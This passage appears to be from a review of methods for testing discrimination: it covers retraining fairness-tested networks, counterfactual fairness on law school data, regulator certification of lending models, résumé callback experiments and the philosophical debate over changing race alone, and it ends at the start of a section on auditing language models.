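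Fan and colleagues added instances found by ExpGA to the training data, increasing its size by 10%, and retrained the network. They then tested it on 1,000 instances that ExpGA had found in the original network. The prediction no longer changed with the protected attribute for about 97% of these instances, on average across tabular and text data. Accuracy on ordinary census records fell from 84.7% to 84.4% after retraining for sex and to 83.3% after retraining for age.

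Retraining fixed most of the discriminatory instances already found, but a new search turned up many others. When Fan and colleagues ran ExpGA again on the retrained credit network, 53.6% of the inputs it tried were still discriminatory instances for age, down from 73.4%. For sex in the census data, the figure fell from 28.7% to 11.1%.

Xiao and colleagues checked real records, which matter more to actual applicants. They retrained their networks on instances from several tools, each time adding 30% of the size of the original data. These are the shares of real records that were instances:

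| Network and attribute | Before | After ADF | After ExpGA | After Latent Imitator | Accuracy before and after Latent Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 16.3% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 88.2%, 87.0% |
| Census, age | 26.9% | 25.6% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 88.2%, 86.9% |
| Credit, age | 42.2% | 34.9% | 38.2% | 34.6% | 100%, 99.97% |
| Bank, age | 27.9% | 27.1% | 25.7% | 17.0% | 93.7%, 92.5% |

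This is the best evidence that natural cases are worth finding. In the census and bank networks, training on ExpGA's instances barely changed how the network treated real people, while training on Latent Imitator's removed between a third and a half of the violations and lowered accuracy by about one point. The credit accuracies mean little because that network had overfitted its 600 records.

Retraining can lower accuracy more than this. After Du and Chen's retraining, the share of discriminatory instances in a fresh search fell by up to 29 percentage points, but one kind of network lost as much as 5.8 points of accuracy.

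None of these networks came close to zero violations. Fan and colleagues reject the simpler repair, removing the protected attribute, because proxies would remain, but retraining leaves the proxies in place too. Each pair differs only in the protected attribute, so training on it can stop the network from using age or sex but not from using a postcode that stands in for race.

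## Law school grades and a causal model of race

A test of counterfactual fairness changes a proxy such as a postcode along with race, if race affects where people live. Kusner and colleagues illustrated this by predicting law students' grades. Their method needs a causal model that data can never fully confirm, and it can give the opposite result to a swap test on the same rule.

### The causal graph

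The data come from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They include each student's race, sex, undergraduate grade-point average (GPA), score on the LSAT entrance exam, and average grade in the first year of law school. A school wants to predict an applicant's average first-year grade.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In Kusner and colleagues' main graph, race, sex and an unobserved trait called "knowledge" each have arrows to GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade. No arrow connects knowledge with race or sex, which amounts to assuming that knowledge has the same distribution in every group. Under that assumption, any true difference in average scores between groups must be an effect of race or sex.

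Each arrow also needs an equation. For example, GPA is a weighted sum of knowledge, race and sex, plus random noise. With the graph and the equations, a tester can work out what would have happened to one student in three steps:

1. Infer the student's unobserved traits from her actual record.
2. Change the protected attribute.
3. Recompute everything the attribute affects, keeping the inferred traits, and run the predictor on the result.

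A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute a and other data x, and for every other value a′,

P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷₐ′ is the prediction after the attribute is changed to a′ and the variables it affects have been updated. The definition uses probabilities because the first step usually gives only a range of likely values for the unobserved traits.

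### A test score that loses five points

Suppose a test score is X = U − 5A, where U is ability and A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with A = 1 scores 60. Her ability must be 65, so with A = 0 she would have scored 65. A school with a cutoff of 63 could use the raw score or add the five points back:

| Rule | Actual applicant (A = 1, X = 60) | Swap test (A = 0, X = 60) | Counterfactual (A = 0, X = 65) |
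|---|---|---|---|
| Admit if X ≥ 63 | refused | refused | admitted |
| Admit if X + 5A ≥ 63 | admitted | refused | admitted |

The rule that uses X alone passes the swap test but fails counterfactual fairness. The rule that uses X + 5A satisfies counterfactual fairness because the sum always equals U, which group membership doesn't affect. It fails the swap test because that test changes A and leaves X at 60, which changes the sum.

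No rule that favours higher scores can pass both tests. The swap test requires the school to treat a 60 the same in both groups, while counterfactual fairness requires it to treat a 60 in the disadvantaged group like a 65 in the other. To meet both requirements, the school would have to treat a 60 like a 65, a 65 like a 70, and so on, until every score got the same decision.

Kusner and colleagues show that an ordinary regression sometimes makes the correction by itself. In their example, an insurer notices that drivers of red cars have more accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, but so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Pricing by colour alone overcharges that group. If the effects are linear, with X = αA + βU for colour and Y = γU for accidents, a regression that includes race predicts

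(γ/β)(X − αA) = γU,

which depends only on aggression. Leaving race out makes the prices unfair. But this works only because race has no other effect on accidents. In the law school model, race also affects first-year grades directly, and a regression that includes race would learn that effect as well.

### What the law school predictors did

Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected every score they had, so they couldn't use any score as it stood. One predictor, Fair K, uses only the inferred knowledge. Another, Fair Add, first predicts GPA and LSAT from race and sex, then uses only how far each student was above or below those predictions. They compared both with two ordinary predictors by root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a miss:

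| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | GPA and LSAT after subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair K's error is about 6% higher than Full's and 4% higher than Unaware's. It's hard to tell from these seemingly small increases how much useful information the fair predictors kept, because the comparison leaves out the error from guessing the average grade for everybody.

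A fair predictor is meant to lose some accuracy, because it ignores the effect of race on first-year grades even though the effect is real. Silva acknowledges that a student admitted because of what she would have achieved in a fairer world still has to study in this one, and that she bears most of the burden if she fails. He would rather institutions shared that burden, for example by making it easier to transfer to another programme, than refused her because she is more likely to struggle.

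Kusner and colleagues then simulated students with their actual race or sex and with a different one. Changing race shifted the predictions of both ordinary models, though Unaware's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference because, in the fitted model, sex had only a weak effect on GPA and almost none on the LSAT.

The simulation assumes that the knowledge model is true. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers normally test causal methods this way, which is a reasonable defence of the method. But the simulation doesn't show that Unaware is unfair to real law students, since that depends on whether the groups actually have the same spread of knowledge.

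### Which effects of an attribute are acceptable

The school has a good reason to add back the five lost points if they came from a biased test, but it may prefer the raw score if they came from a choice that applicants made freely. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, but a slightly higher rate after adjusting for department. If department choice is resolving, sex discriminates only through effects on admission that don't pass through department choice.

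Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable that the attribute affects and that should not influence the decision, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. Most variables are neither proxies nor resolving variables, and they describe two ways of treating these. A sceptic objects to every path from race to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, while someone with a more benevolent view accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. If nobody has classified the LSAT, only the sceptic objects to its use.

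They also show how to cancel a proxy's influence. Suppose interviewers take three points off for certain names. A predictor that uses the interview score can add the three points back for those names, so that the prediction stays the same when the name changes and the score changes with it. Any other effect of race on the score remains. A tester who changed the name but kept the score fixed would see the prediction move by three points, and would wrongly conclude that the predictor penalised or rewarded the name.

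No statistical check can settle these questions alone. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two causal graphs that can produce identical data, so approval rates, error rates and any other quantity calculated from the data would be the same for both. The best predictor is also the same, but it discriminates in only one of the graphs, so someone still has to argue for which graph is right.

### Finding counterparts among real people

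A tester can also use situation testing, which compares a complainant with real applicants. The tester finds applicants similar to the complainant in her own group and in the other group, then compares the decisions they received. For the applicant who scored 60, the tester would compare people who scored about 60 in each group.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, argue that this ignores how group membership affected her score. They compare people like her with people in the other group who resemble her counterfactual self, which here means people with scores of about 65. They call this "fairness given the difference" and extend it to combinations such as sex and race. Their method uses real decisions instead of simulated ones, but the tester still needs a causal model to work out the score of 65.

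FlipTest, the method that Black and colleagues applied to hair length and work experience, needs no causal model. It pairs members of one group with members of the other to minimize the total distance within pairs, as the Earthmover distance does. In practice, a neural network approximates this matching and generates a counterpart for each person. The tester then lists the people who did better than their counterparts and those who did worse.

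With an exact one-to-one matching, the two lists are the same length if and only if the groups have equal approval rates. If both lists are long and equal in length, the model may therefore be treating people unequally despite statistical parity. In the hiring example, a model trained to equalise hiring rates favoured women with long hair and disfavoured women with short hair.

Black and colleagues also tried FlipTest on Chicago arrest records, using a classifier they had deliberately biased by making it rely on drug arrests as well as age. It marked 3,683 Black people as at high risk of involvement in a shooting, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low risk, only 4 had white counterparts marked as high risk. Drug arrests differed most, and most consistently, between the 1,290 and their counterparts, so FlipTest found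 the planted bias. In a separate check with two identical groups, approximation error and limited data still produced lists of 167 and 148 people whose results differed from their counterparts', so short lists may be noise.

On the law school data, FlipTest led to similar conclusions to Kusner and colleagues' causal model. The five-point example suggests why. If ability is spread equally in both groups, the matching pairs a 60 in the disadvantaged group with a 65 in the other, as the causal model does. But if the disadvantaged group's average ability happened to be two points lower, the matching would pair 60 with 67, while the causal answer would still be 65. FlipTest treats the whole difference between the groups as if membership had produced it. Black and colleagues therefore present its results as a starting point for investigation, not as proof of causation.

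### A regulator certifying a bank

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, design a procedure for a regulator to decide whether a bank may use a lending model. The bank discloses what data it collects, which inputs the model uses and how it calculates them. The regulator can run the model but doesn't see inside it. She lists the sensitive variables, such as sex, and decides which inputs to allow despite their correlation with sex. She might allow salary, for example, if the bank can show a business need for it. An allowed input plays the same role as a resolving variable.

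Chockler and Halpern call a model fair if no applicant's decision changes when the sensitive variables change and the allowed inputs stay fixed. Kusner and colleagues require only that the probabilities of the decisions stay the same.

The regulator also has to look for proxies, because editing the field for religion doesn't change inputs that the bank collects separately, such as the religious holidays mentioned in someone's social media posts. She checks whether the other inputs reveal more about the sensitive variables than the allowed inputs do. An input can reveal more when combined with others, even if it reveals nothing by itself. For example, if equal numbers of men and women own pets, but pet ownership is correlated with salary only among men, then pet ownership reveals something about sex only when combined with salary.

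The regulator needs to know how the bank calculates its inputs because an allowed input can encode a forbidden one. A bank might convert salaries to its own units and set the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, turning 87,325 into 87,320 or 87,321. The rule X + 5A also uses group membership to alter a number. It fails Chockler and Halpern's test unless the regulator allows the adjusted score as an input, so she has to judge whether the adjustment corrects a bias or creates one.

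Allowing an input can even make a fair model unfair. Suppose that in a bank's data, every woman has a low salary and low impulsivity, and every man has a high salary and high impulsivity. The bank's model approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everyone. If the regulator allows salary, the test changes a woman's sex to male and her impulsivity to high, but keeps her salary low. The model refuses this applicant and fails the test, although no such man exists in the bank's data.

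Chockler and Halpern prove that certifying a model for every possible applicant is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm, because the regulator needs only one applicant and two values of the sensitive variable. Proving that no violation exists is as hard as proving that a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. For any formula φ, a bank could approve everyone in group 0 but approve members of group 1 only when their other data make φ true. The bank is fair exactly when φ is always true. No known method solves every problem of this kind in polynomial time, and 1,000 yes/no inputs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants.

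Chockler and Halpern don't expect this to matter much in practice, because a regulator cares about people who actually apply. Checking one person takes only one run for each combination of sensitive values, so two sexes and five races need ten runs, which makes individual complaints easy to investigate. Searching for proxies looks harder. They leave an efficient method for future work, and concede that a bank with better machine learning than the regulator might exploit correlations that she can't find.

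### The dispute over statistical parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness achieves little more than equal rates across groups. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies statistical parity if it relies only on unobserved traits that are independent of group membership. Silva agrees that this holds in the simplest case but argues that it does not hold in general. For example, parents' religion influences an applicant's religion but not the other way round, so a predictor could use the parents' religion and still be counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's. Yet it could give applicants of different religions very different average predictions.

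They also claim the converse, that a trivial modification makes any predictor with statistical parity counterfactually fair. Their proof defines the person's unobserved trait as the prediction itself. Parity makes this trait independent of the group, so changing the group does not change the prediction.

Silva objects that calling a number a trait doesn't mean it would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to another group. In his counterexample, each person has a score they would get in group 0 and another they would get in group 1, but only one is observed. The two scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The predictor reports how many standard deviations a person's score is above or below their own group's average, which satisfies parity.

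If ρ = 1, someone one standard deviation above her group's average would also be one standard deviation above average in the other group, and her prediction wouldn't change. If ρ = 0.5, she would be only half a standard deviation above average there, give or take 0.87. Nobody can observe both scores for one person, so even an experiment can't measure ρ. The equation X = U − 5A implies that ρ = 1, because it subtracts exactly five points from every member of the group.

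Silva is right about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter call their causal model trivial and say they are considering a case where they may choose it themselves. On that reading, the proof is valid but establishes little, because for any predictor with equal rates, one can invent a model under which it counts as fair.

Their experiments are more useful. They reran the law school predictors and tested whether predictions differed among the four combinations of race and sex. They also tried a simple alternative that converts each student's result to standard deviations above or below the average for the student's group, then rescales it using the average and spread of all students' results.

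| Predictor | Error | p-value for equal predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fair K | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Fair Add | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Simple rescaling | 0.919 | 0.98 |

Fair Add assumes that what remains of the scores after subtracting the effects of race and sex is independent of both. Kusner and colleagues explain in their appendix that if this assumption holds, Fair Add's predictions must satisfy statistical parity. The predictions clearly fail parity, which is evidence that the assumption is wrong for these students. Fair K's success is consistent with the knowledge model but doesn't confirm it, because a predictor can satisfy parity even when its causal model is wrong.

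Rosenblatt and Witter say their simple methods beat the existing ones on fairness, accuracy and efficiency, though rescaling is more accurate than Fair K but not Fair Add. They also favour rescaling because it keeps students in the same order within each group, while Fair K and Fair Add reshuffled a sample of 40 Black men. Silva replies that these test scores predict first-year grades so weakly that even an ordinary regression ranks students very differently than their true grades do. That makes the reshuffling unsurprising, though a rejected applicant might still want to know why she was ranked where she was.

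### Policies that every party would reject

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to how counterfactual fairness affects decisions. They simulated 100,000 college applicants in two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities and so lower average preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test score. Its admissions officers all wanted more graduates, but differed in how much they valued admitting more of the disadvantaged group, from not at all to a great deal.

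The best counterfactually fair policy was to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. Another policy with the same number of places produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group, so every admissions officer would prefer it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a better policy of this kind exists for almost every possible population.

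To see why the result is a lottery, suppose the highest admission chance anyone has is 90%. Counterfactual fairness requires that person's possible counterparts in the other group to have an average chance of 90% too. Nobody has more than 90%, so each counterpart must have exactly 90%. If changing someone's race could lead to any test score, these counterparts include everyone in the other group. The same argument in reverse gives everyone in the first group 90% as well. If the college also used age, which race doesn't affect, it could admit people by age but still not by score.

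The college doesn't need a lottery if race shifts every score by the same amount. It can then use a separate cutoff for each group, such as 60 and 65, which is what the rule X + 5A does. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. In Silva's example, the college has a usable policy if ρ is exactly 1, but if ρ is 0.99, only a lottery is counterfactually fair. The requirement is hard to apply to admissions decisions because such a small change in ρ matters so much and nobody can measure ρ.

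Silva answers such objections by separating predictions from decisions. He says counterfactual fairness determines what information a prediction may use, and a college can then pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. He thinks anyone who expects the condition alone to produce an optimal policy has misunderstood it. This describes its purpose fairly, but the difficulty remains. The college has to estimate an applicant's knowledge from her scores, and if her scores would have varied unpredictably in the other group, so would the estimate.

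### Testing without a known graph

Even if race can be treated as a cause, few testers have a causal graph they can defend. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) presents a method that roughly halved the measured effect of the protected attribute on predicted law school grades, from 0.135 to 0.066, with almost no increase in error. But the method takes the causal model as given, and the paper acknowledges that several models can fit the same data.

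*Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests a model without using a causal graph. It changes the sensitive attribute, leaves the other inputs alone, and checks whether the model's outputs before and after have nearly the same distribution. The tester chooses how much difference to tolerate, so a gap between 73% and 73.5% needn't count as unfair. The paper calls this counterfactual fairness, but it is a form of swap test and, like the net gap, it lets opposite changes cancel out.

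*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) keeps the causal approach but considers many graphs. It starts with a set of graphs that fit the data equally well and uses expert knowledge to narrow the set. For each remaining graph, an algorithm samples the values that the fairness measure could take, and the tester reports a range. Unlike a single estimate, a wide range shows that the data don't determine the answer.

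In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério (2026) repeatedly resamples the data, uses software to infer causal graphs, and keeps the graphs that agree with what experts know. The result is a fairness measure with a confidence interval that reflects disagreement among the graphs. The method assumes no hidden variables, so it couldn't represent the law school model, which depends on students' unobserved knowledge.

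*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) trains fair predictors from partial knowledge of how clusters of variables affect one another. On census, German credit and student data, its method had a better average combination of accuracy and fairness than all but two of the models it was compared with. The method is designed to keep the average prediction the same whichever value everyone's attribute is set to. Kusner and colleagues had warned against this kind of target, because a predictor can meet it while strongly favouring half of the people and harming the other half. To measure unfairness on real data, the researchers had to take complete causal graphs from earlier work, so their results still depend on those graphs being right.

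## Fictitious résumés and what a changed name stands for

A paired test needs no causal graph because researchers write the applicant's résumé themselves, rather than working out what it would have been in another racial group. They put a name on it at random and send it to real employers. Two large US experiments found that employers reply less often to applicants with distinctively Black names. Researchers now use the same design and names to audit AI models, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies them to language models. The gap in replies is well established, but a name can convey more than race, and some scholars argue that no test can change race alone.

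### Callbacks in Boston and Chicago

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They adapted the résumés from those of real job seekers and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker group. They sent most employers two résumés from each group, randomly giving one of the two a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name.

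They chose first names that were much more common in one race than in the other on Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. They then asked 30 people in Chicago to guess the race of a person with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents didn't perceive them as Black names.

These are the shares of résumés that led to a callback:

| Résumés | White names | Black names |
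|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% |

Overall, résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

They also stress that a stronger résumé helped white applicants more, by 2.3 points against 0.5. This finding is less certain, because if the résumés are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

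A swap test runs one application twice, but an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. The résumés sent for each job therefore differed in content as well as in name, and an employer may have preferred one for its content. Random assignment balances out these differences only on average, so the experiment measures the net gap, 3.2 points, and not the causal discrimination score. The callback rates show only that the score lies between 3.2% and 16.1%. It would be 3.2% if every résumé affected by the name did worse under a Black name, and 16.1% if no résumé would have earned a callback under both names.

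The design also provides little evidence about any one employer. Of the 220 employers who called anyone, 111 favoured the white names and 46 favoured the Black names, but some of these employers were presumably just choosing the better résumé.

### Which large employers discriminate

To learn about a particular employer, a tester has to apply to it many times. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) did this with 108 Fortune 500 companies in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They aimed to test 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent up to four pairs of applications for each job. Each pair had one Black name and one white name. They sent 83,643 applications in all.

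Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The 2.1-point gap is 9% of the Black contact rate, far below the 50% that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. Much of that difference arises because these companies replied to far more applicants. In percentage points, the gaps are closer (2.1 and 3.2).

Some companies had much larger gaps than others. After allowing for sampling error, the standard deviation between companies was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues flagged 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method that keeps the expected share of wrongly flagged companies to 5% or less, so about 22 of the 23 should be correctly identified. Car dealers and repairers, general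 retailers and restaurants were overrepresented among the flagged companies.

The gaps were smaller at more profitable companies, at federal contractors, and at companies where callbacks came from a central phone number. They varied little with which outside firm ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain why some employers had larger gaps than others.

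They also estimate that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of the jobs. If discrimination occurred in only 7%, the gap in those jobs would have to average about 30 points to produce the overall gap of 2.1 points. The same overall gap could therefore come from a small penalty in almost every job or a severe one in a few.

Employers contacted men and women at about the same rate overall, but the gap in contact rates varied more between companies for sex than for race, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the differences cancelled out in the average, much as opposite changes cancel out in a model's net gap.

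### What else a name suggests

An employer who reads "Lakisha" may infer that the applicant is Black, but also that she grew up poor. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check how far their names differed in social background. The table gives the share of babies whose mothers had finished high school:

| Group | Names in the experiment | All babies in the group |
|---|---|---|
| White girls | 91.7% | 83.9% |
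| Black girls | 61.0% | 70.2% |
| White boys | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Black boys | 66.7% | 68.9% |

Choosing distinctive names exaggerated the class difference. The gap between white and Black mothers was 14 points across all girls, but 31 points among girls with the names used in the experiment.

Bertrand and Mullainathan give two reasons to doubt that class explains the gap in callbacks. First, if employers were reacting to class, names from more educated families should have done better within each group. The correlation was slightly or moderately negative in all four groups, though never statistically significant. With about nine names in a group, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.7 to be significant, so this check would have missed all but a very strong link. The second reason is more persuasive. They assigned addresses at random, and applicants with addresses in wealthier neighbourhoods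 got more callbacks. If employers had mainly been assuming that Black applicants were poor, a good address should have helped those applicants more than white ones, but it didn't.

Employers act on what they think a name implies, while birth records show only who has it. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites work by Gaddis and others as showing that Black names prompt beliefs about an applicant's class, and other studies in which the names prompted beliefs about criminal records. An employer could hold such beliefs about everyone with a Black name, regardless of their mother's education.

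The choice of names can also change the result. In Boston and Chicago, résumés with the name Ebony got callbacks more often than those with the name Emily (9.6% against 7.9%), so a tester who used only those two names would have found a gap in favour of the Black applicant. The rate for Aisha was only 2.2%. Among white men's names, it was 15.9% for Brad and 5.9% for Todd. Much of this is noise, since each female name appeared on about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70. The differences exceeded what chance could easily produce only among the Black women's names.

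Kline and colleagues reduced this problem by using 19 first names for each combination of race and sex. They found no significant differences between first names within each combination and concluded that the names mainly conveyed race and sex. This is good evidence that a few odd names didn't drive the result, but weaker evidence that assumptions about class didn't, because an employer who assumed that every applicant with a Black name was poor would treat all those names alike.

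Names can also suggest age. Kline and colleagues chose names common among people born in the late 1970s, but their applicants were between 22 and 58, so some had names unusual for their age. The names for both races came from the same years, which should limit the effect on the racial gap. Testing for discrimination against immigrant groups is harder, because a foreign name may lead an employer to wonder about the applicant's English or right to work as well as her ethnicity.

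### The objection that race cannot change alone

These checks treat class as something extra that a name conveys along with race. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) thinks it is wrong to separate the two this way. She criticizes a common definition of discrimination that also appears in US case law. Under *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), the question is whether the employer would have treated an otherwise identical employee of another race the same way.

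Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To measure the effect of race by this definition, a tester has to change race and leave everything else about the applicant as it was.
2. The tester therefore needs to know which features belong to race and which are separate from it.
3. Race is not a physical trait that later acquired social consequences. Slavery, segregation and unequal access to schools and jobs created the categories, and the resulting social meanings are part of what it is to be Black or white.
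4. Those meanings affect how an employer reads the rest of a résumé.
5. Two identical résumés with a Black name and a white name therefore don't describe the same applicant in two races. To the employer, they describe two people who differ in several ways.

Suppose both résumés list a high school diploma. An employer who knows that many cities neglected Black schools may think less of the Black applicant's diploma. The tester could give her one from a well-known, mostly white school, but the employer might then suspect that affirmative action had helped her. An integrated school might be a neutral choice, but some cities have very few. Each choice is defensible, but none makes the two applicants look the same to the employer.

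Kohler-Hausmann argues that if a tester blocked every such inference, leaving only skin colour or the sound of a name, race would be like freckles. An employer who dislikes freckles is irrational and perhaps unkind, but civil rights laws do not protect freckled people. Racial discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the meanings the tester removed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument about sex. In the Berkeley admissions case, where women applied to more competitive departments, the usual causal analysis holds the department fixed and changes the applicant's sex. This assumes modularity, meaning that each causal link could change without disturbing the others. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, just as being unmarried is part of being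 a bachelor, not an effect of it. If so, a tester can't change these supposed effects and assume that "woman" still means the same thing.

### Changing what the employer perceives

Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that experiments with fictitious résumés change the employer's perception of the applicant's race, not the race itself. This avoids having to explain how a person's race could be altered, because a different name can change what the employer believes. It also fits a discrimination complaint, which is about how the employer responded.

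Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's 2024 paper is largely an answer to this proposal. They ask what else people perceive when they perceive race, and give the example of a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips, with a pointed hat and warts for some viewers and without them for others. If the hat changed only which group viewers thought she belonged to, they would all have seen the same act. More plausibly, the hat also changed what she seemed to be doing, so that some viewers saw a witch casting a spell and others saw a woman talking to herself.

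Giving two people the same record can even create a difference between them. Suppose a prosecutor reads that police arrested a white man and a Black man in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may be surprised by the white man's presence there but not by the Black man's.

If beliefs about class are part of perceiving race, a researcher who removes class from the effect of a name also removes part of the effect they set out to measure. The researcher has also made a moral judgment that employers may act on those beliefs. US law is less permissive, and Kline and colleagues expect courts to treat a claim that Black names predict lower productivity as a pretext for illegal discrimination.

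Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends the causal reading without reducing race to perception. He points out that Greiner and Rubin's approach depends on who first perceived the applicant's race and when, but a gap in callbacks is evidence of discrimination no matter how many people were on the hiring committee. On his account, the name is a signal of race because names vary with race outside the experiment. The tester changes the signal to what it would plausibly have been if the applicant had belonged to the other group. A resulting change in callbacks shows an effect of race, even though the tester never changes anyone's race.

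Weinberger compares this with testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a tester can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though authenticity is valuable only because of social convention. This seems a sound answer to the claim that a socially constructed category can't be studied by changing one thing at a time. It doesn't show that the signal conveys only race, and Weinberger admits that his account offers no way to separate race from class.

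He also accepts that some tests fail for the reason Kohler-Hausmann gives. After the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a male Clinton and a female Trump, played by actors who copied the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Viewers could still have held the real Clinton's sex against her. People read a man's smile differently from a woman's, so perhaps the male actor should have smiled less. The same could be true of his other gestures, and a tester who adjusted them all would no longer be changing only one thing. Changing the name on a résumé avoids most of this problem, because the employer never meets the applicant.

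Even with a written record, there can be two ways to change one attribute. Weinberger discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. If the tester changes only the employee's sex, the record describes a woman married to a man, and she keeps her job. If the tester also keeps the marriage same-sex, the record describes a woman married to a woman, and she loses it. The first version shows sex discrimination and the second doesn't. Repeating the test can't settle whether sexual orientation belongs with sex, so someone has to decide. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that firing someone for their sexual orientation violates Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans sex discrimination at work.

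### Which uses of a paired test survive

The two sides disagree less about the experiments than about how to interpret them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't dispute the moral conclusions drawn from much of this work, including both résumé experiments. On their view, a callback gap is evidence of discrimination because employers ought to treat applicants with these credentials alike, whatever their race. Weinberger would add that a claim of racial discrimination is weak if the employer would have treated a person of another race the same way. Both points seem right, so a tester needs a measured difference and a reason why it should not exist.

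The objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that employers respond to names, which rests on random assignment and not on a theory of race. The comparison between companies also holds. Every company in Kline and colleagues' experiment received applications with names from the same lists, so the lists can't explain why some had much larger gaps than others. A regulator can use those differences to decide which companies to investigate, even if the results would not win a lawsuit by themselves.

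The objection does rule out reading the 2.1 points as the effect of race apart from everything that race suggests to an employer. The figure also doesn't measure the total disadvantage of being Black in the job market. The experiment gives both groups the same education and experience, so it leaves out any earlier discrimination that affected who obtained them. It covers only the first reply to an application, and only people with distinctive names.

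A result of no difference can be hard to interpret. Suppose prosecutors charge Black and white people with the same arrest records at the same rate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this shows fair treatment only if the same record ought to count equally for both. If police arrest Black people more readily, a Black man with no arrests has avoided a greater risk of arrest, and his clean record may deserve more weight. Kline and colleagues also mention that an employer that shows no difference in callbacks may still discriminate at the interview, or against applicants with qualifications that the researchers didn't test.

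People can also dispute what a clear difference shows. In the Harvard lawsuit that ended affirmative action in US admissions, the plaintiffs' expert considered an Asian American man, not from a disadvantaged background, with a 25% chance of admission. The expert estimated that the applicant's chance would exceed 36% if Harvard treated him as white and 95% if it treated him as African American, with his other characteristics unchanged. Kohler-Hausmann argues that even if these figures are right, they don't establish a discriminatory wrong. People who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether fairness requires giving applicants with the same academic record the same chance, and no swap test could resolve that disagreement.

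Some decisions don't allow a paired test. A police department deciding how many officers to send to a neighbourhood already knows who lives there, and no researcher can present it with the same neighbourhood but different residents. Kohler-Hausmann would instead look at how the department sets targets, gives orders and rewards its officers.

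## Language models judging résumés that differ only in the name

A tester can submit the same résumé to a language model many times and change only the name, because the model keeps no memory of earlier résumés unless the tester supplies them. The field experiments could not send an employer the same résumé twice. Researchers have run such audits of language models since at least 2023 and have reported bias in both directions, sometimes for the same model. In recent models the average gaps are mostly small, and how the tester poses the question can affect the output as much as the applicant's race.

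### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

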